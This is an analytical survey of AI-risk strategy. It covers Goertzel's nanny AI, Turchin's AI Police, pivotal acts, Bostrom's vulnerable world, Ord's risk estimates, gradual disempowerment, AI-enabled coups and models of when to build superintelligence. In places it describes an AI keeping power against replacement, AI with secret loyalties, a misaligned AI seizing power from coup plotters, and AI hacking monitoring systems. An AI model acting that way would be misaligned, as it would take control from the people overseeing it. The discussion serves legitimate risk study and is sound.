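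According to the encyclopedia entry *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of Yudkowsky's institute objected that building a safe nanny requires solving most or all of the problems of Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's term for a superintelligence that reliably cares about people. Goertzel thought the nanny was much easier to build because it does not radically rewrite itself, so nobody has to ensure that its goals would survive such a rewrite.

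That removes one hard problem, but the programmers still have to express the goals correctly, and most of the safeguards depend on the nanny understanding them. For example, to avoid doing what most people would oppose, it must predict their opinions accurately and care about the result. Goertzel conceded that an AI that misunderstood its goals might also misunderstand the instruction to listen to criticism. He answered only "Oops" to the question of what would happen if someone spotted a fatal flaw just after the launch, when nobody could undo it.

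He also dismissed the worry that the nanny would try to keep its power. In his view, an AI has reason to seek power only when it competes with others about as strong as itself, and the nanny would have no such rivals. But power is useful for almost any goal, with or without rivals, and the nanny has a particular reason to keep it. Its instructions are to prevent technologies that would interfere with its work, including any AI intelligent enough to replace it. Goertzel also suggested launching the nanny again if nobody knew how to build a good successor after 200 years. The time limit is therefore a weak guarantee.

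Somebody would also have to put the nanny in charge. Goertzel thought one party could impose it on everyone else, or the most powerful governments could cooperate more closely than they do now. He favoured an open, international project, partly because its builders would find it harder to hide a command that made the nanny obey only them.

### Turchin's AI Police

Alexey Turchin agreed that something had to police AI research but objected that Goertzel's nanny was superintelligent and would be hard to control. His 2018 paper *Narrow AI Nanny* describes how a government might police the research with narrow AI, meaning programs that are good at one kind of task, such as recognising faces or breaking codes.

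The intelligence service of a nuclear superpower would use narrow AI to gain a decisive advantage over every other country. It would then take over the world and set up a surveillance system, the AI Police, to look for unauthorised AI research and for biological and nuclear threats. After that it would either ban advanced AI research or let it continue slowly along some safe path.

The service would need to know that it was ahead before it acted. Turchin's precedent was Allied codebreaking in the Second World War. Allied machines could read German messages, and the Germans' failure to adopt harder codes suggested that they had no comparable machines. His example of policing was New Orleans's use of Palantir software to pick out potential criminals from their activity on social networks.

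Programs like these have no goals of their own, so the plan largely avoids the problem of aligning an AI. The danger comes instead from the people who use them. Turchin admitted that the plan meant starting a war against the whole world without the overwhelming advantage that only a superintelligence could guarantee. He expected any lead to last no more than a year, and a government that overestimated its lead could cause a world war. Even a successful takeover might produce a totalitarian or thoroughly corrupt world government, and the people in charge would more likely be nationalists than advocates of AI safety.

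Turchin called his plan the logical course for a hypothetical rational agent but did not recommend it. He preferred a United Nations committee on global risks, though he thought it would also need AI Police. He also assumed that narrow AI was advancing while general AI lagged behind. That assumption is less accurate now, since the leading companies put most of their effort into general models.

### What counts as a pivotal act

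Both nannies were meant to perform what Yudkowsky and his colleagues called a pivotal act. *Pivotal act*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, defines this as an act that will make a large positive difference "a billion years later". By 2021 researchers used the term for actions that secure a good future or make one far more likely. They usually meant preventing anybody from building a catastrophic AI.

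A limited AI might do this directly, by stopping hostile superintelligences from arising anywhere for a while. It might instead copy the minds of fifty researchers into computers and run them 10,000 times as fast, giving each of them more than 800 years to work on alignment in one calendar month. Making some people far more intelligent than anyone alive would also count. Curing cancer or proving the Riemann hypothesis would not, because the danger from AI would be just as great afterwards. One borderline case Arbital lists is a world government that monitors dangerous technology, which is roughly what Turchin described.

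The article compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck in which the aces are superintelligences, black if hostile and red if friendly. A card that stops the dealing before any ace appears completely changes the outcome, though not necessarily for the better. A card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 per cent is welcome but not pivotal. The definition is strict because researchers might otherwise claim that almost any work on AI indirectly helps to save the world. It also sets a demanding test for designers of limited AI, who have to name a pivotal act that an AI could perform while being much safer to build than one that can do anything. Google Maps, for example, is safe but fails the test because it can't perform a pivotal act.

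Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act was burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI. He did not recommend this, and thought it was slightly more than would be necessary. He wanted an example he could disown, because he thought every known pivotal act was politically unacceptable. He would have accepted an AI that carried out a pivotal act with a less than 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people.

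### The argument that no weak AI will do

In 2022 Yudkowsky set out his case against relying on weak AI in *AGI Ruin*, an essay that MIRI now publishes in a revised form. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Soon after one group can build an AI capable of killing everyone, several others will be able to do so too.
2. If the first group holds back, or builds only something weak and harmless, that does not stop the others, and one of them will eventually build the lethal AI.
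3. Survival therefore requires something that stops them all.
4. People cannot do this by themselves, because their opponents are about as capable as they are and do not want to be stopped. They need an AI that can do things they could not work out how to do.
5. An AI that capable is not safe by default.
6. So no AI is both weak enough to be safe by default and strong enough to stop the others.

If the argument is sound, anyone who wants to use an AI to stop other dangerous AIs must first align one that is itself dangerous. Yudkowsky thought researchers were not on course to do that in time.

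He expected that two years after the leading group became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well, because chips were everywhere and researchers kept publishing better algorithms. If all the powerful groups held back, they would only delay the danger until weaker groups caught up, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped completely. How many groups could catch up depends on how long the chips for training large models remain scarce.

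Simple arithmetic supports the claim that somebody would eventually go ahead. Suppose ten developers could each build a lethal AI, and each has a 95 per cent chance of holding back in any given year. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.60. Over several years it falls quickly:

| Each developer's reliability per year | All ten hold back for 1 year | For 5 years | For 10 years |
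|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.006 |
| 99% | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| 99.9% | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Real developers influence one another. If they all obeyed the same law or were frightened by the same accident, they might hold back or go ahead together, and the chance of a year without a defector could be as high as 0.95. If one developer's restraint tempted another to take its customers, the chance could be as low as 0.50. A defector may also fail to build anything lethal. If only one attempt in five succeeded, the chance of avoiding disaster would be 0.90 for one year and 0.37 for ten. So even quite reliable developers could not be relied on to prevent disaster for long if each remained free to choose, but a government or an agreement between states might make all ten more reliable at once.

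Yudkowsky's argument does not show that only an AI could stop the developers. MIRI's Rob Bensinger restated the wider case for disaster as premises and a conclusion in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* (2023), at the request of the philosopher David Chalmers. In his version, disaster follows unless there is a breakthrough in alignment or global coordination before somebody builds an AI that can reason about all the hard sciences as well as people do. Bensinger thought both breakthroughs very unlikely. But the doubt about coordination is a political forecast, and someone more hopeful about governments can accept everything Yudkowsky wrote about weak AI without sharing his conclusion about survival.

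The weakest part of the argument is the claim that people need an AI to do what they could not work out for themselves. An AI no more intelligent than a person may still achieve what people can't, because a million copies of it can work cheaply. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, used human officers and informers to watch one small country closely. Nobody could afford to watch every computer in the world that way, but AI of ordinary human intelligence might make it affordable.

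A large state could stop other developers with its own army, money and laws rather than power gained from AI, which is why Turchin expected a government to be able to act on a modest lead in AI. The countries that make the best chips could close the factories without using any AI. They mainly lack the will, and a frightening demonstration might change that. These measures might only delay a lethal AI, though, because somebody could rebuild the factories, and better algorithms could eventually make older chips sufficient to build one.

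Yudkowsky had stronger reasons for thinking that a sufficiently capable AI is not safe by default. Abilities carry over from one task to another. Nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones, and an AI able to destroy all the world's GPUs would be able to do much else. Developers also usually train an AI through many failed attempts, but they could not make a thousand failed attempts to destroy the GPUs, because people would notice. The AI would therefore have to learn in safe conditions and then behave well in very different, dangerous ones.

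Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, thought this described the wrong kind of system. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he predicted that developers would train AI on smaller tasks that give quick feedback, then combine these abilities in large projects that at first involved many people. A whole organisation might then achieve something enormous that no single member could, as when people build an airliner, and its members could inspect one another's work. This makes a catastrophic surprise less likely only if the checks work, and people would still have to trust whoever directed the project.

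### Whether "nobody has named one" means "none exists"

Yudkowsky also pointed out that nobody had named a pivotal act that a weak AI could perform, although people had looked. A failed search is evidence that no such act exists, but its strength depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that such an act exists. If the searchers had a 90 per cent chance of finding and announcing an act that existed, their failure to name one lowers that estimate to about 9 per cent. If they had only a 20 per cent chance, the estimate falls to about 44 per cent.

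The people searching in 2022 were a fairly small community thinking about AI that nobody had yet built, and anyone who did think of a way to disable every rival's computers would have had good reason not to publish it. The lack of a published method therefore supports Yudkowsky's conclusion but does not prove it. He also argued more generally that stopping everyone takes a great deal of power, but this supports his conclusion only if most of that power has to come from the AI.

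### Critch: many institutions

Andrew Critch, also an AI researcher, agreed that a weak AI could not perform a pivotal act. But he took this as a reason why no single group should attempt one, and argued that even intending to do so causes harm.

A laboratory that plans to destroy its rivals' computers has to hire people who are willing to violate other companies' property and other countries' borders. When staff leave, the rivals are likely to learn of the plan. They will fear that the laboratory may destroy the world by mistake, and will hurry to perform their own pivotal act first. The laboratory's chief executive also has reason to worry, because an employee willing to do such things might steal a copy of the AI and use it against the company.

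These harms begin as soon as a group adopts the plan, perhaps years before it has a capable enough AI, so the plan can make the world less safe even if nobody ever carries it out. A pivotal act could still be worth attempting, since someone who expects certain death otherwise may accept a very dangerous race.

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch proposed aiming for the same kind of change through the separate actions of many institutions. His example was an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes much more secure and a network of devices can use electromagnetic pulses to disable any computers that seem to be running a rogue AI. Imposing this on the world would be a pivotal act if one group did it alone. Critch called it a pivotal process if some companies designed the devices, others built them, and various states installed them in their own territory.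 He thought the process would be safer than the act, because the world would change piece by piece and no laboratory would need to plan an attack.

Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. Another commenter pointed out that a system able to recognise rogue AI would have to be complicated, and that a clever AI could probably hack it.

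Critch had asked his readers to assume that the immune system would work, so the technical doubts do not affect his main point. Yudkowsky's question about countries that refuse does affect it, because sharing the work does not remove the need for coercion if even one unprotected country could cause a catastrophe for everyone. Sharing the work does change who decides to use coercion. Many governments have to agree at each stage, and any of them can object before the system is complete, so it may never be completed.

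### Christiano: gradual contributions

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano rejected the search for a single decisive act. He agreed with Yudkowsky that powerful AI might permanently disempower humanity, and that getting every country to refrain from building it would be very difficult. But he thought aligned AI systems could gradually reduce the danger. They could speed up alignment research, make regulation easier by demonstrating the danger convincingly, and use up what he called the "free energy" that a hostile AI would need to grow quickly. For example, if aligned systems have already repaired most security holes and do most of the profitable work, a hostile AI has fewer computers to take over and fewer ways to make money.

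Ten measures that each remove a tenth of whatever risk remains would together remove almost two thirds of the original risk, leaving about 35 per cent (0.9 multiplied by itself ten times). They would do so even though none of them is pivotal and each resembles the card described on Arbital as welcome but not decisive. This calculation assumes that the measures do not overlap. Even then, the remaining third is far too much if the original risk was close to certainty, as Yudkowsky believed.

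The disagreement therefore depends largely on how AI develops. Christiano expected that weaker systems would do useful research, and reveal many of the problems, well before any AI could overpower humanity. Yudkowsky expected many of the problems to appear only in systems that were already dangerous, when one failure might leave no chance to try again. If Christiano was right, limited AI can be very useful without ever being used to stop anyone from building dangerous AI. But he still thought that AI would eventually become "wildly superhuman" and wanted the earlier systems to make that transition safer, so he was not proposing a way to live without superintelligence.

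### Why a pivotal act cannot be a rule for everyone

Christiano also objected that a laboratory powerful enough to restrict everybody else's computers could dictate almost anything else too, so governments would rightly regard it as a threat to their existence. He thought Yudkowsky greatly underestimated how hard it would be to take over the world in secret and how forcefully governments would respond.

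Yudkowsky meant his plan for a single group, but other groups can follow the same reasoning. If the first group to believe it has a safe AI is supposed to use it to disable all the others, a group that is wrong about its AI will do so too. If each of ten groups has an independent 5 per cent chance of making that mistake, the chance that at least one does is about 40 per cent. Even if every group were right about its AI, two that built one at about the same time would attack each other, and any group that expected this would have a reason to attack early.

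The rule cannot be limited to groups whose AI is safe unless outsiders can check, and a secret project does not let them. A rule that every group could follow would have to give the decision to an authority they all recognised, such as an international body, so the act would no longer be unilateral.

A successful act would not protect people from other dangers either. Burning every GPU would do nothing about nuclear weapons or an engineered virus, and it would protect people from AI only until somebody made new chips. A group that wanted to keep people safe from all these dangers would have to keep watching and intervening, which is the job Goertzel designed his nanny to do.

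## 2019 to 2026: Dangers that remain if superintelligence is never built

Even if a pivotal act or a treaty stopped superintelligence for good, people would go on inventing other things, and some of those might be just as dangerous. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and the rest have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided one through luck rather than careful policy.

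Bostrom's main example comes from nuclear history. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. An atomic bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if it had needed only some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Szilard could not have warned other physicists without spreading the secret. If the government had closed every physics department, the dismissed physicists would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. Sooner or later, anyone who wanted to destroy a city could have done so.

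The hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. That condition has three features:

- States cannot watch their citizens closely enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to break the law.
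- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and governments have very varied motives. Many are largely self-interested, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. Humanity could recover from that, so devastation is not necessarily an existential catastrophe. Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, not that it is true.

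He distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people can devastate civilisation | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | States or other powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do so | Nuclear weapons that let whoever strikes first escape retaliation |
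| 2b | A great many people each gain by doing a little harm, and the total is devastating | A climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than the real one |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden risk, and even people who cooperate well decide to use it | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet |

Bostrom mentions the race to build superintelligence as a possible case of type 2a, because a leading developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe AI and losing its lead to someone more reckless. A ban on superintelligence would remove that case but would not change the rest of the table.

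### Preventive policing and global governance

Bostrom considered several ways to make a vulnerable world safe and found most of them too narrow. Giving up all new technology would leave humanity permanently stagnant, which he counts as an existential catastrophe. Giving up a particular line of research can make sense, and he suggests abandoning laser enrichment of uranium, but this works only for dangers that people recognise in time. Developing protective technology first would not provide lasting safety if attackers keep their advantage however far both sides advance.

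Reducing the number of people who want to destroy things would not help much either. Bostrom thought it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city if it were easy, or over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. Halving such a group might reduce the risk from type 1 technologies by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows even roughly how many attackers a future weapon would require. For example, the number might be equally likely to lie between 1 and 10, between 10 and 100, and so on up to 100,000. In that case, 100,000 potential attackers would certainly be enough, and 50,000 would still have about a 94 per cent chance of being enough.

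That leaves two remedies, which Bostrom thought would together deal with most vulnerabilities. *Preventive policing* means states can stop any individual or small group from doing something highly illegal, with almost no failures. *Effective global governance* means the world can reliably solve the most serious problems between states, even when some states have strong reasons to cheat or refuse to join.

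To show what the policing might involve, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that point in all directions. AI programs classify what the wearer is doing and send anything suspicious to a human officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. Bostrom calculated that at $140 per person a year, covering the whole world would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP. Recognising suspicious behaviour in video does not take superintelligence, so a ban on superintelligence would not prevent anyone from building such a system.

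Prevention would have to be extremely reliable. Suppose that 8,000 people each try once to release a virus that could kill billions. Even if police had a 99.99 per cent chance of stopping each attempt, the expected number of successes would be 0.8, and the chance of at least one would be about 55 per cent.

Policing would do little about type 2a dangers, where the states themselves are the threat. It might make them worse, since governments with firm control over their populations have fought the bloodiest wars. Global governance could address these dangers by forbidding every state to use the weapon. Some dangers would need both remedies. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone, and the others would have to force it to. Neither remedy reliably prevents a type 0 disaster, because by definition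 people would go ahead even if they were cooperating.

### The risk of permanent tyranny

A government that can stop any small group from breaking the law can also stop any resistance movement. Bostrom concedes that his remedies could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority control every part of life. If a bad ideology captured a world government, it might be "game over for political progress", because nobody could set up a rival system to show that another way was better.

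Bostrom's 2002 list of existential catastrophes included such a government, so by that standard the remedies might cause an existential catastrophe in order to prevent a devastation from which humanity would probably recover. They look more attractive if the black ball could kill everyone.

Bostrom doubts that states could wait for a specific danger to appear and still have time to build the surveillance system. The superpowers spent decades under an obvious threat of nuclear war and achieved only limited disarmament, whereas a blogger might explain how to misuse a new biological discovery within days of its publication. He therefore suggests that states could develop the capacity in advance and leave most of it unused. He admits that this amounts to "turnkey totalitarianism", which is dangerous even if nobody intends to use it.

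Bostrom has two replies. First, the designers could require several independent bodies to give permission before the system operates, and could show officials only the information they legitimately need. These safeguards work best against a single corrupt official or agency. They are less reassuring after a coup, when one faction may control all of those bodies. Second, a careful project begun in calm times might forestall a more dangerous one begun in a panic. Bostrom thinks the benefits might outweigh the risk, but does not say whether they do.

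In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, his response to Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson questioned whether the danger is growing. He noted that many people in technology say small groups can do increasing damage with guns, germs or computers, but that he had yet to see a data series showing this for any of these harms. He also worried that "bad cases make bad law", meaning that people reason badly about policy when they start from unlikely extremes. The missing trend is good evidence against a steady increase, but weaker evidence against a sudden discovery like Bostrom's easy bomb, which would not have shown up in the figures beforehand.

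The scientist Michael Nielsen takes the danger seriously but rejects a simple choice between catastrophe and a police state. He has called for research into "provably beneficial surveillance", which would use cryptography and open designs to limit what the watchers can learn. Similarly, suppliers of synthetic DNA can already check an order against a list of dangerous sequences without revealing the order to whoever keeps the list. This is much less intrusive than making everyone wear a camera, but it requires people to know what to look for, which they may not with a new black ball. A later government could also replace a system that had been proven beneficial.

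*How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) uses the term "recipe for ruin" for a cheap, simple procedure with which an ordinary person or small group could do catastrophic damage. Nielsen expects people to discover one eventually under existing institutions. Whether a procedure counts as one depends partly on what else exists, since a pathogen that would devastate one population may not harm another that is immune. But he thinks there may be "dominant" recipes that no defence can reliably stop, and that the only protection against those may be to suppress the research that leads to them. Even his preferred kind of surveillance would then have to support a prohibition.

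### How much of the risk is not from AI

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, put numbers on the main existential risks in his book *The Precipice* (2020). He estimated a total risk of 1 in 6 over the following century, including 1 in 10 from unaligned AI. To find what would remain without that AI risk, let r be the risk from everything else. If the two are independent, humanity gets through the century only by avoiding both:

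(1 − 1/10) × (1 − r) = 1 − 1/6.

So 1 − r is 0.833 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.926, and r is about 7 per cent, or 1 in 14. By these figures, that risk would remain even if the problem of unaligned AI were solved perfectly. Most of it comes from engineered pandemics, which Ord put at 1 in 30, and from dangers he could not yet specify. He put nuclear war and climate change at about 1 in 1,000 each, because he thought humanity would probably recover even from very severe cases.

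These are Ord's own judgements, and he warned that any of them could easily be wrong by a factor of three. The figures are also rounded, and his separate estimates for everything except AI add up to nearly 9 per cent rather than 7. In a 2024 review of the book's estimates, he thought that the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen, while the changes for pandemics and AI were more mixed. He gave no new figures for these risks or for the total of 1 in 6.

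The assumption of independence matters more than the rounding. If AI would help terrorists design viruses, stopping AI would also lower the risk of an engineered pandemic, and less than 7 per cent would remain. If superintelligence would have produced a defence against those viruses, the remaining risk would be higher. The calculation also assumes that a ban could remove all of the AI risk, but AI near human level can be dangerous too, and it might do some kinds of harm without seeking power.

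### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of their societies through a long series of ordinary improvements in AI. They reason that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on human participation. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to adopt and spread them. If AI takes over these roles, people lose much of the influence that came from being needed, even if they keep the right to vote.

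In the economy, a firm replaces a worker because AI is cheaper, and later lets AI make more of its decisions because people are too slow. As wages fall, people also matter less as customers. A government that gets most of its revenue from automated companies has less reason to care what ordinary taxpayers want. If AI also does the policing and paperwork, the government no longer has to worry about strikes or officials who refuse orders. In culture, AI produces more of what people read and watch, and may also become their friend or adviser. Ideas that harm people could then spread more easily, because a society whose people became less healthy or productive would no longer fall behind its rivals.

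Each change makes the others easier. Companies that profit from automation can pay for lobbying and media that present it as desirable. New laws may then give AI more authority, which allows further automation. A country that holds back may lose money and military power to countries that do not. The process resembles Bostrom's type 2b because each firm or voter may act sensibly while their combined actions harm everyone, and no single decision is an obvious place to stop.

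Tom Davidson, who studies the risks of advanced AI, doubts that this would disempower everyone. In *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, he points out that national income would not disappear along with wages. Suppose workers now receive 60 per cent of it and property owners 40 per cent. If AI does all the work and AI systems own nothing, the human property owners receive 100 per cent. Even if AI systems earned wages, governments could tax them heavily and give the money to people. Davidson also expects people with money to shape culture through what they buy.

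He finds it especially hard to see how the people at the top would lose power. The leaders of a few countries and AI companies are few enough to negotiate with each other, and they could ask truthful AI systems to warn them of the danger. He therefore thinks the process would more likely concentrate power in a few people, unless the AI was misaligned. He guesses that well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely to disempower everyone than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI is to occur. He adds that a gradual danger gives people time to understand it and respond.

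Defenders of the argument answer that ownership on paper may bring little control. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but the king does not decide how to spend them. Property is also only as secure as the state that protects it, and the state might have little reason to protect people it no longer needs. Sceptics reply that English kings lost their power through war and revolution, or the fear of them, rather than through quiet, gradual change. In culture, consumers may not restrain producers if the producers shape what consumers want.

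Davidson also worked out a version that he found more convincing than he expected. In it, about twenty leading AI companies and several rival blocs compete, and whoever uses slightly misaligned AI gains an advantage. People adopt beliefs that justify what they are doing, for example that an AI's own projects are a perfectly good use of resources. Those who object use less AI and own a shrinking share of the economy. The scenario requires AI that is somewhat misaligned but not actively seeking power. Davidson suspects that this state would be unstable, because researchers would have millions of AI systems working on alignment.

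Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would hold it back. He says they treat technology as the driving force and have society slide smoothly towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". He expects people to interpret what is happening, organise and fight over it, so the process might stop, reverse or suddenly change direction. He adds that some of the most serious disruption may come from how people react to the prospect of advanced AI, as well as from the AI itself.

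This makes a steady decline less likely, although a violent conflict over AI might be no safer. The timing of the resistance also matters, because workers can force changes by striking only while employers still need them, before AI replaces them. By the time the harm is obvious to everyone, the people affected may have lost their best means of opposing it.

### AI-enabled coups

Davidson worries more about people who seize power deliberately. *AI-enabled coups* (2025), which he wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, analyses how a small group could do so. Overthrowing a government has always required the cooperation of many people, who can refuse. In Moscow in August 1991, elite troops declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. A leader with robot soldiers and AI officials would need far fewer people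 to cooperate.

According to the report, three things would make such a coup easier. AI systems might be openly loyal to one person, such as a president who insists that military AI obey every order. They might instead have secret loyalties. For example, an AI company's chief executive could build these into models that the government later buys and trusts. Or a small group might have exclusive access to AI that is better than human experts at planning, hacking or designing weapons. Anyone with one of these advantages might stage a military coup, build up their own armed force, or gradually remove the checks on an elected government.

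Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups, and that outside experts inspect models for secret loyalties. They also want several groups to share access to the most powerful systems, so that nobody can use them without the others finding out. These measures would help because a coup with few human participants has few potential whistleblowers. But an AI that refuses illegal orders has to judge which orders are illegal, and during a constitutional crisis both sides may claim to be the lawful government. Armed forces will be reluctant to buy weapons that might disobey them.

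A commenter on the report argues that the plotters might not end up in charge. They would have to trust AI to seize power for them, and could not easily keep it under human control while it did so. If the AI was misaligned, it could keep the power for itself. If it instead handed the country to the plotters, that would be evidence that alignment was working. The commenter concludes that coup attempts mainly raise the chance of a takeover, whether by people or by AI. This is another reason to prevent them, though it also means the report may be too confident about who would win.

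In a footnote to his 2019 paper, Bostrom considered what would happen if AI police could suppress any revolt and robots could replace workers. A ruler might then be able to kill much of the population without being overthrown or ruining the economy. He thought such a ruler would probably also have less reason to do it, since the police would keep the ruler safe and automation could make everyone rich. Even so, the population's safety would depend entirely on the ruler.

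### What a ban on superintelligence would change

A ban that worked perfectly but allowed AI up to about human level would affect these dangers in different ways:

| Danger | Likely effect of the ban | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover by a superintelligence | Reduces it | Nobody builds one |
| A race between states to build one first | Reduces it | There is no prize, as long as states trust one another to comply |
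| Natural pandemics and nuclear war over other disputes | Mostly leaves them alone | They do not depend on superintelligence |
| Engineered pandemics and other recipes for ruin | Reduces or worsens them | Research slows down on both weapons and defences |
| Gradual disempowerment | Slows it at most | Human-level AI can already replace most workers |
| AI-enabled coups | Reduces some and may worsen others | Nobody has superintelligence, but enforcement may concentrate access to the best permitted AI |
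| Permanent tyranny | Worsens it if enforcement requires mass surveillance | A government can use the same system against opponents |

The effect on recipes for ruin is the hardest to judge. Nielsen expects superintelligence to greatly speed up their discovery. He says that without the prospect of superintelligence, he would probably leave the dangers of science and technology to future generations. He also argues that obedience would not make a superintelligence safe, since a dictator or doomsday cult could use an obedient one to do enormous harm. On this view, a ban makes other technologies safer by giving people more time to deal with each one. Bostrom's 2002 argument that an early superintelligence would help with defence counts against a ban. Which effect is larger depends on whether defences would keep up without superintelligence, and on how much risk accumulates while everyone waits.

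A ban would also weaken some of the answers to gradual disempowerment. In *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, Davidson relies on superintelligent advisers to warn leaders of a coming disaster and on superintelligent researchers to correct any remaining misalignment, and a ban would rule out both. People could better understand and supervise the remaining AI, but firms would still save money by replacing workers with it. Slowing the process would help only if people used the extra time to protect their incomes and political rights while others still needed their work.

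The risk of a coup depends largely on who enforces the ban. If only one government or international project were allowed to run the most capable permitted systems, its leaders would have the exclusive access that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn about. Inspectors from several rival countries would make that access harder to exploit. The risk of tyranny depends more on the hardware. As long as dangerous AI requires large numbers of scarce chips, inspectors can concentrate on chip factories and data centres and leave ordinary people alone. If an ordinary computer became sufficient, enforcing the ban would require surveillance much closer to Bostrom's panopticon.

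## 2020 to 2026: Models of the cost and benefit of waiting

Delaying superintelligence gives researchers time to make it safer, but the risks of pandemics, nuclear war and other disasters continue in the meantime. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished between state risks and step risks, which Ord later renamed transition risks. A *state risk* lasts as long as some condition does, so it adds up over time. For example, each year that countries keep nuclear weapons ready to fire brings another chance of nuclear war. A *transition risk* comes from moving from one condition to another, and people face it once. Someone who lives under a volcano faces a state risk, while driving away on a bad mountain road is a transition risk. Waiting for the road to be repaired makes the drive safer but means living under the volcano for longer.

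Building the first superintelligence would be a transition. Delay always adds state risk, but it reduces the transition risk only if people use the time to make superintelligence safer.

### A simple timing model

Suppose there is a 0.2 per cent chance each year that something other than superintelligence destroys humanity, and that a safe superintelligence would end this background risk. Suppose also that a superintelligence built today would have a 20 per cent chance of destroying humanity, and that safety research halves this chance every ten years. If people build it after t years, their chance of survival is

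0.998^t × (1 − 0.2 × 0.5^(t/10)).

The first factor is the chance of getting through the wait, and the second is the chance that the transition then goes well. The table also shows two variations:

| Years of waiting | Survival in the basic case | If the transition risk stays at 20% | If the background risk is only 0.02% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 10 | 88% | 78% | 90% |
| 30 | 92% | 75% | 97% |
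| 50 | 90% | 72% | 98% |
| 100 | 82% | 65% | 98% |

In the basic case, the best wait is about 28 years. Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as it improves the odds of a good transition by a larger proportion than the 0.2 per cent lost by waiting. The first year improves the odds by about 1.7 per cent. By year 50, the transition is more than 99 per cent likely to be safe, and another year improves the odds by only about 0.04 per cent.

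If the transition risk never falls, waiting achieves nothing, and the choice is between building superintelligence at once and never building it. Building it at once gives an 80 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely. Without it, the chance of having survived falls below 80 per cent after about 111 years and keeps falling. Never building it is therefore the better choice for someone who cares mainly about the next century, but not for someone who cares about the next million years.

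Lowering the background risk by other means makes it better to wait longer. At 0.02 per cent a year, the best wait is about 61 years. If the background risk starts at 0.2 per cent a year but halves every 20 years, people who never build superintelligence have about a 94 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely, and even the best-timed launch would raise that only to about 95 per cent. They could then reach existential security, a state in which total existential risk is low and stays low, almost as reliably without superintelligence as with it.

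These figures are only illustrative. The model also assumes that one decision-maker controls the date, and that a safe superintelligence would end every other danger, including those from its owners.

### Growth as a way out of danger

Some economists have studied how the speed of technological progress in general affects the chance of extinction. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 working paper, *Existential Risk and Growth*, faster growth makes a dangerous period more dangerous at first but improves humanity's chances in the long run. A later version, co-written with the economist Philip Trammell, contains several models (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2024).

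The simplest model assumes that the yearly risk of catastrophe depends only on how advanced technology is. If humanity takes 100 years to get through a stage that carries a risk of 0.5 per cent a year, its chance of surviving that stage is about 61 per cent. If it develops twice as fast, it takes 50 years and the chance rises to 78 per cent. If it stops at that stage, catastrophe is eventually certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of a shock that returned the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might fall, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

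This model gives no reason to expect that more advanced technology will ever be safe. A second one therefore lets society give up some consumption for safety. If A is the level of technology and x is the fraction of possible consumption that people actually enjoy, then

consumption = A × x

yearly risk = constant × A^α × x^β.

Since α is positive, new technology makes the world more dangerous unless people respond. Since β is larger than α, they can reduce the risk by holding consumption constant and spending all further growth on safety. A planner chooses x each year to balance present consumption against the value of survival. As people become richer, they value extra consumption less and survival more, so the planner spends more on safety. The yearly risk rises and then falls, a pattern Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar idea about pollution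 and income.

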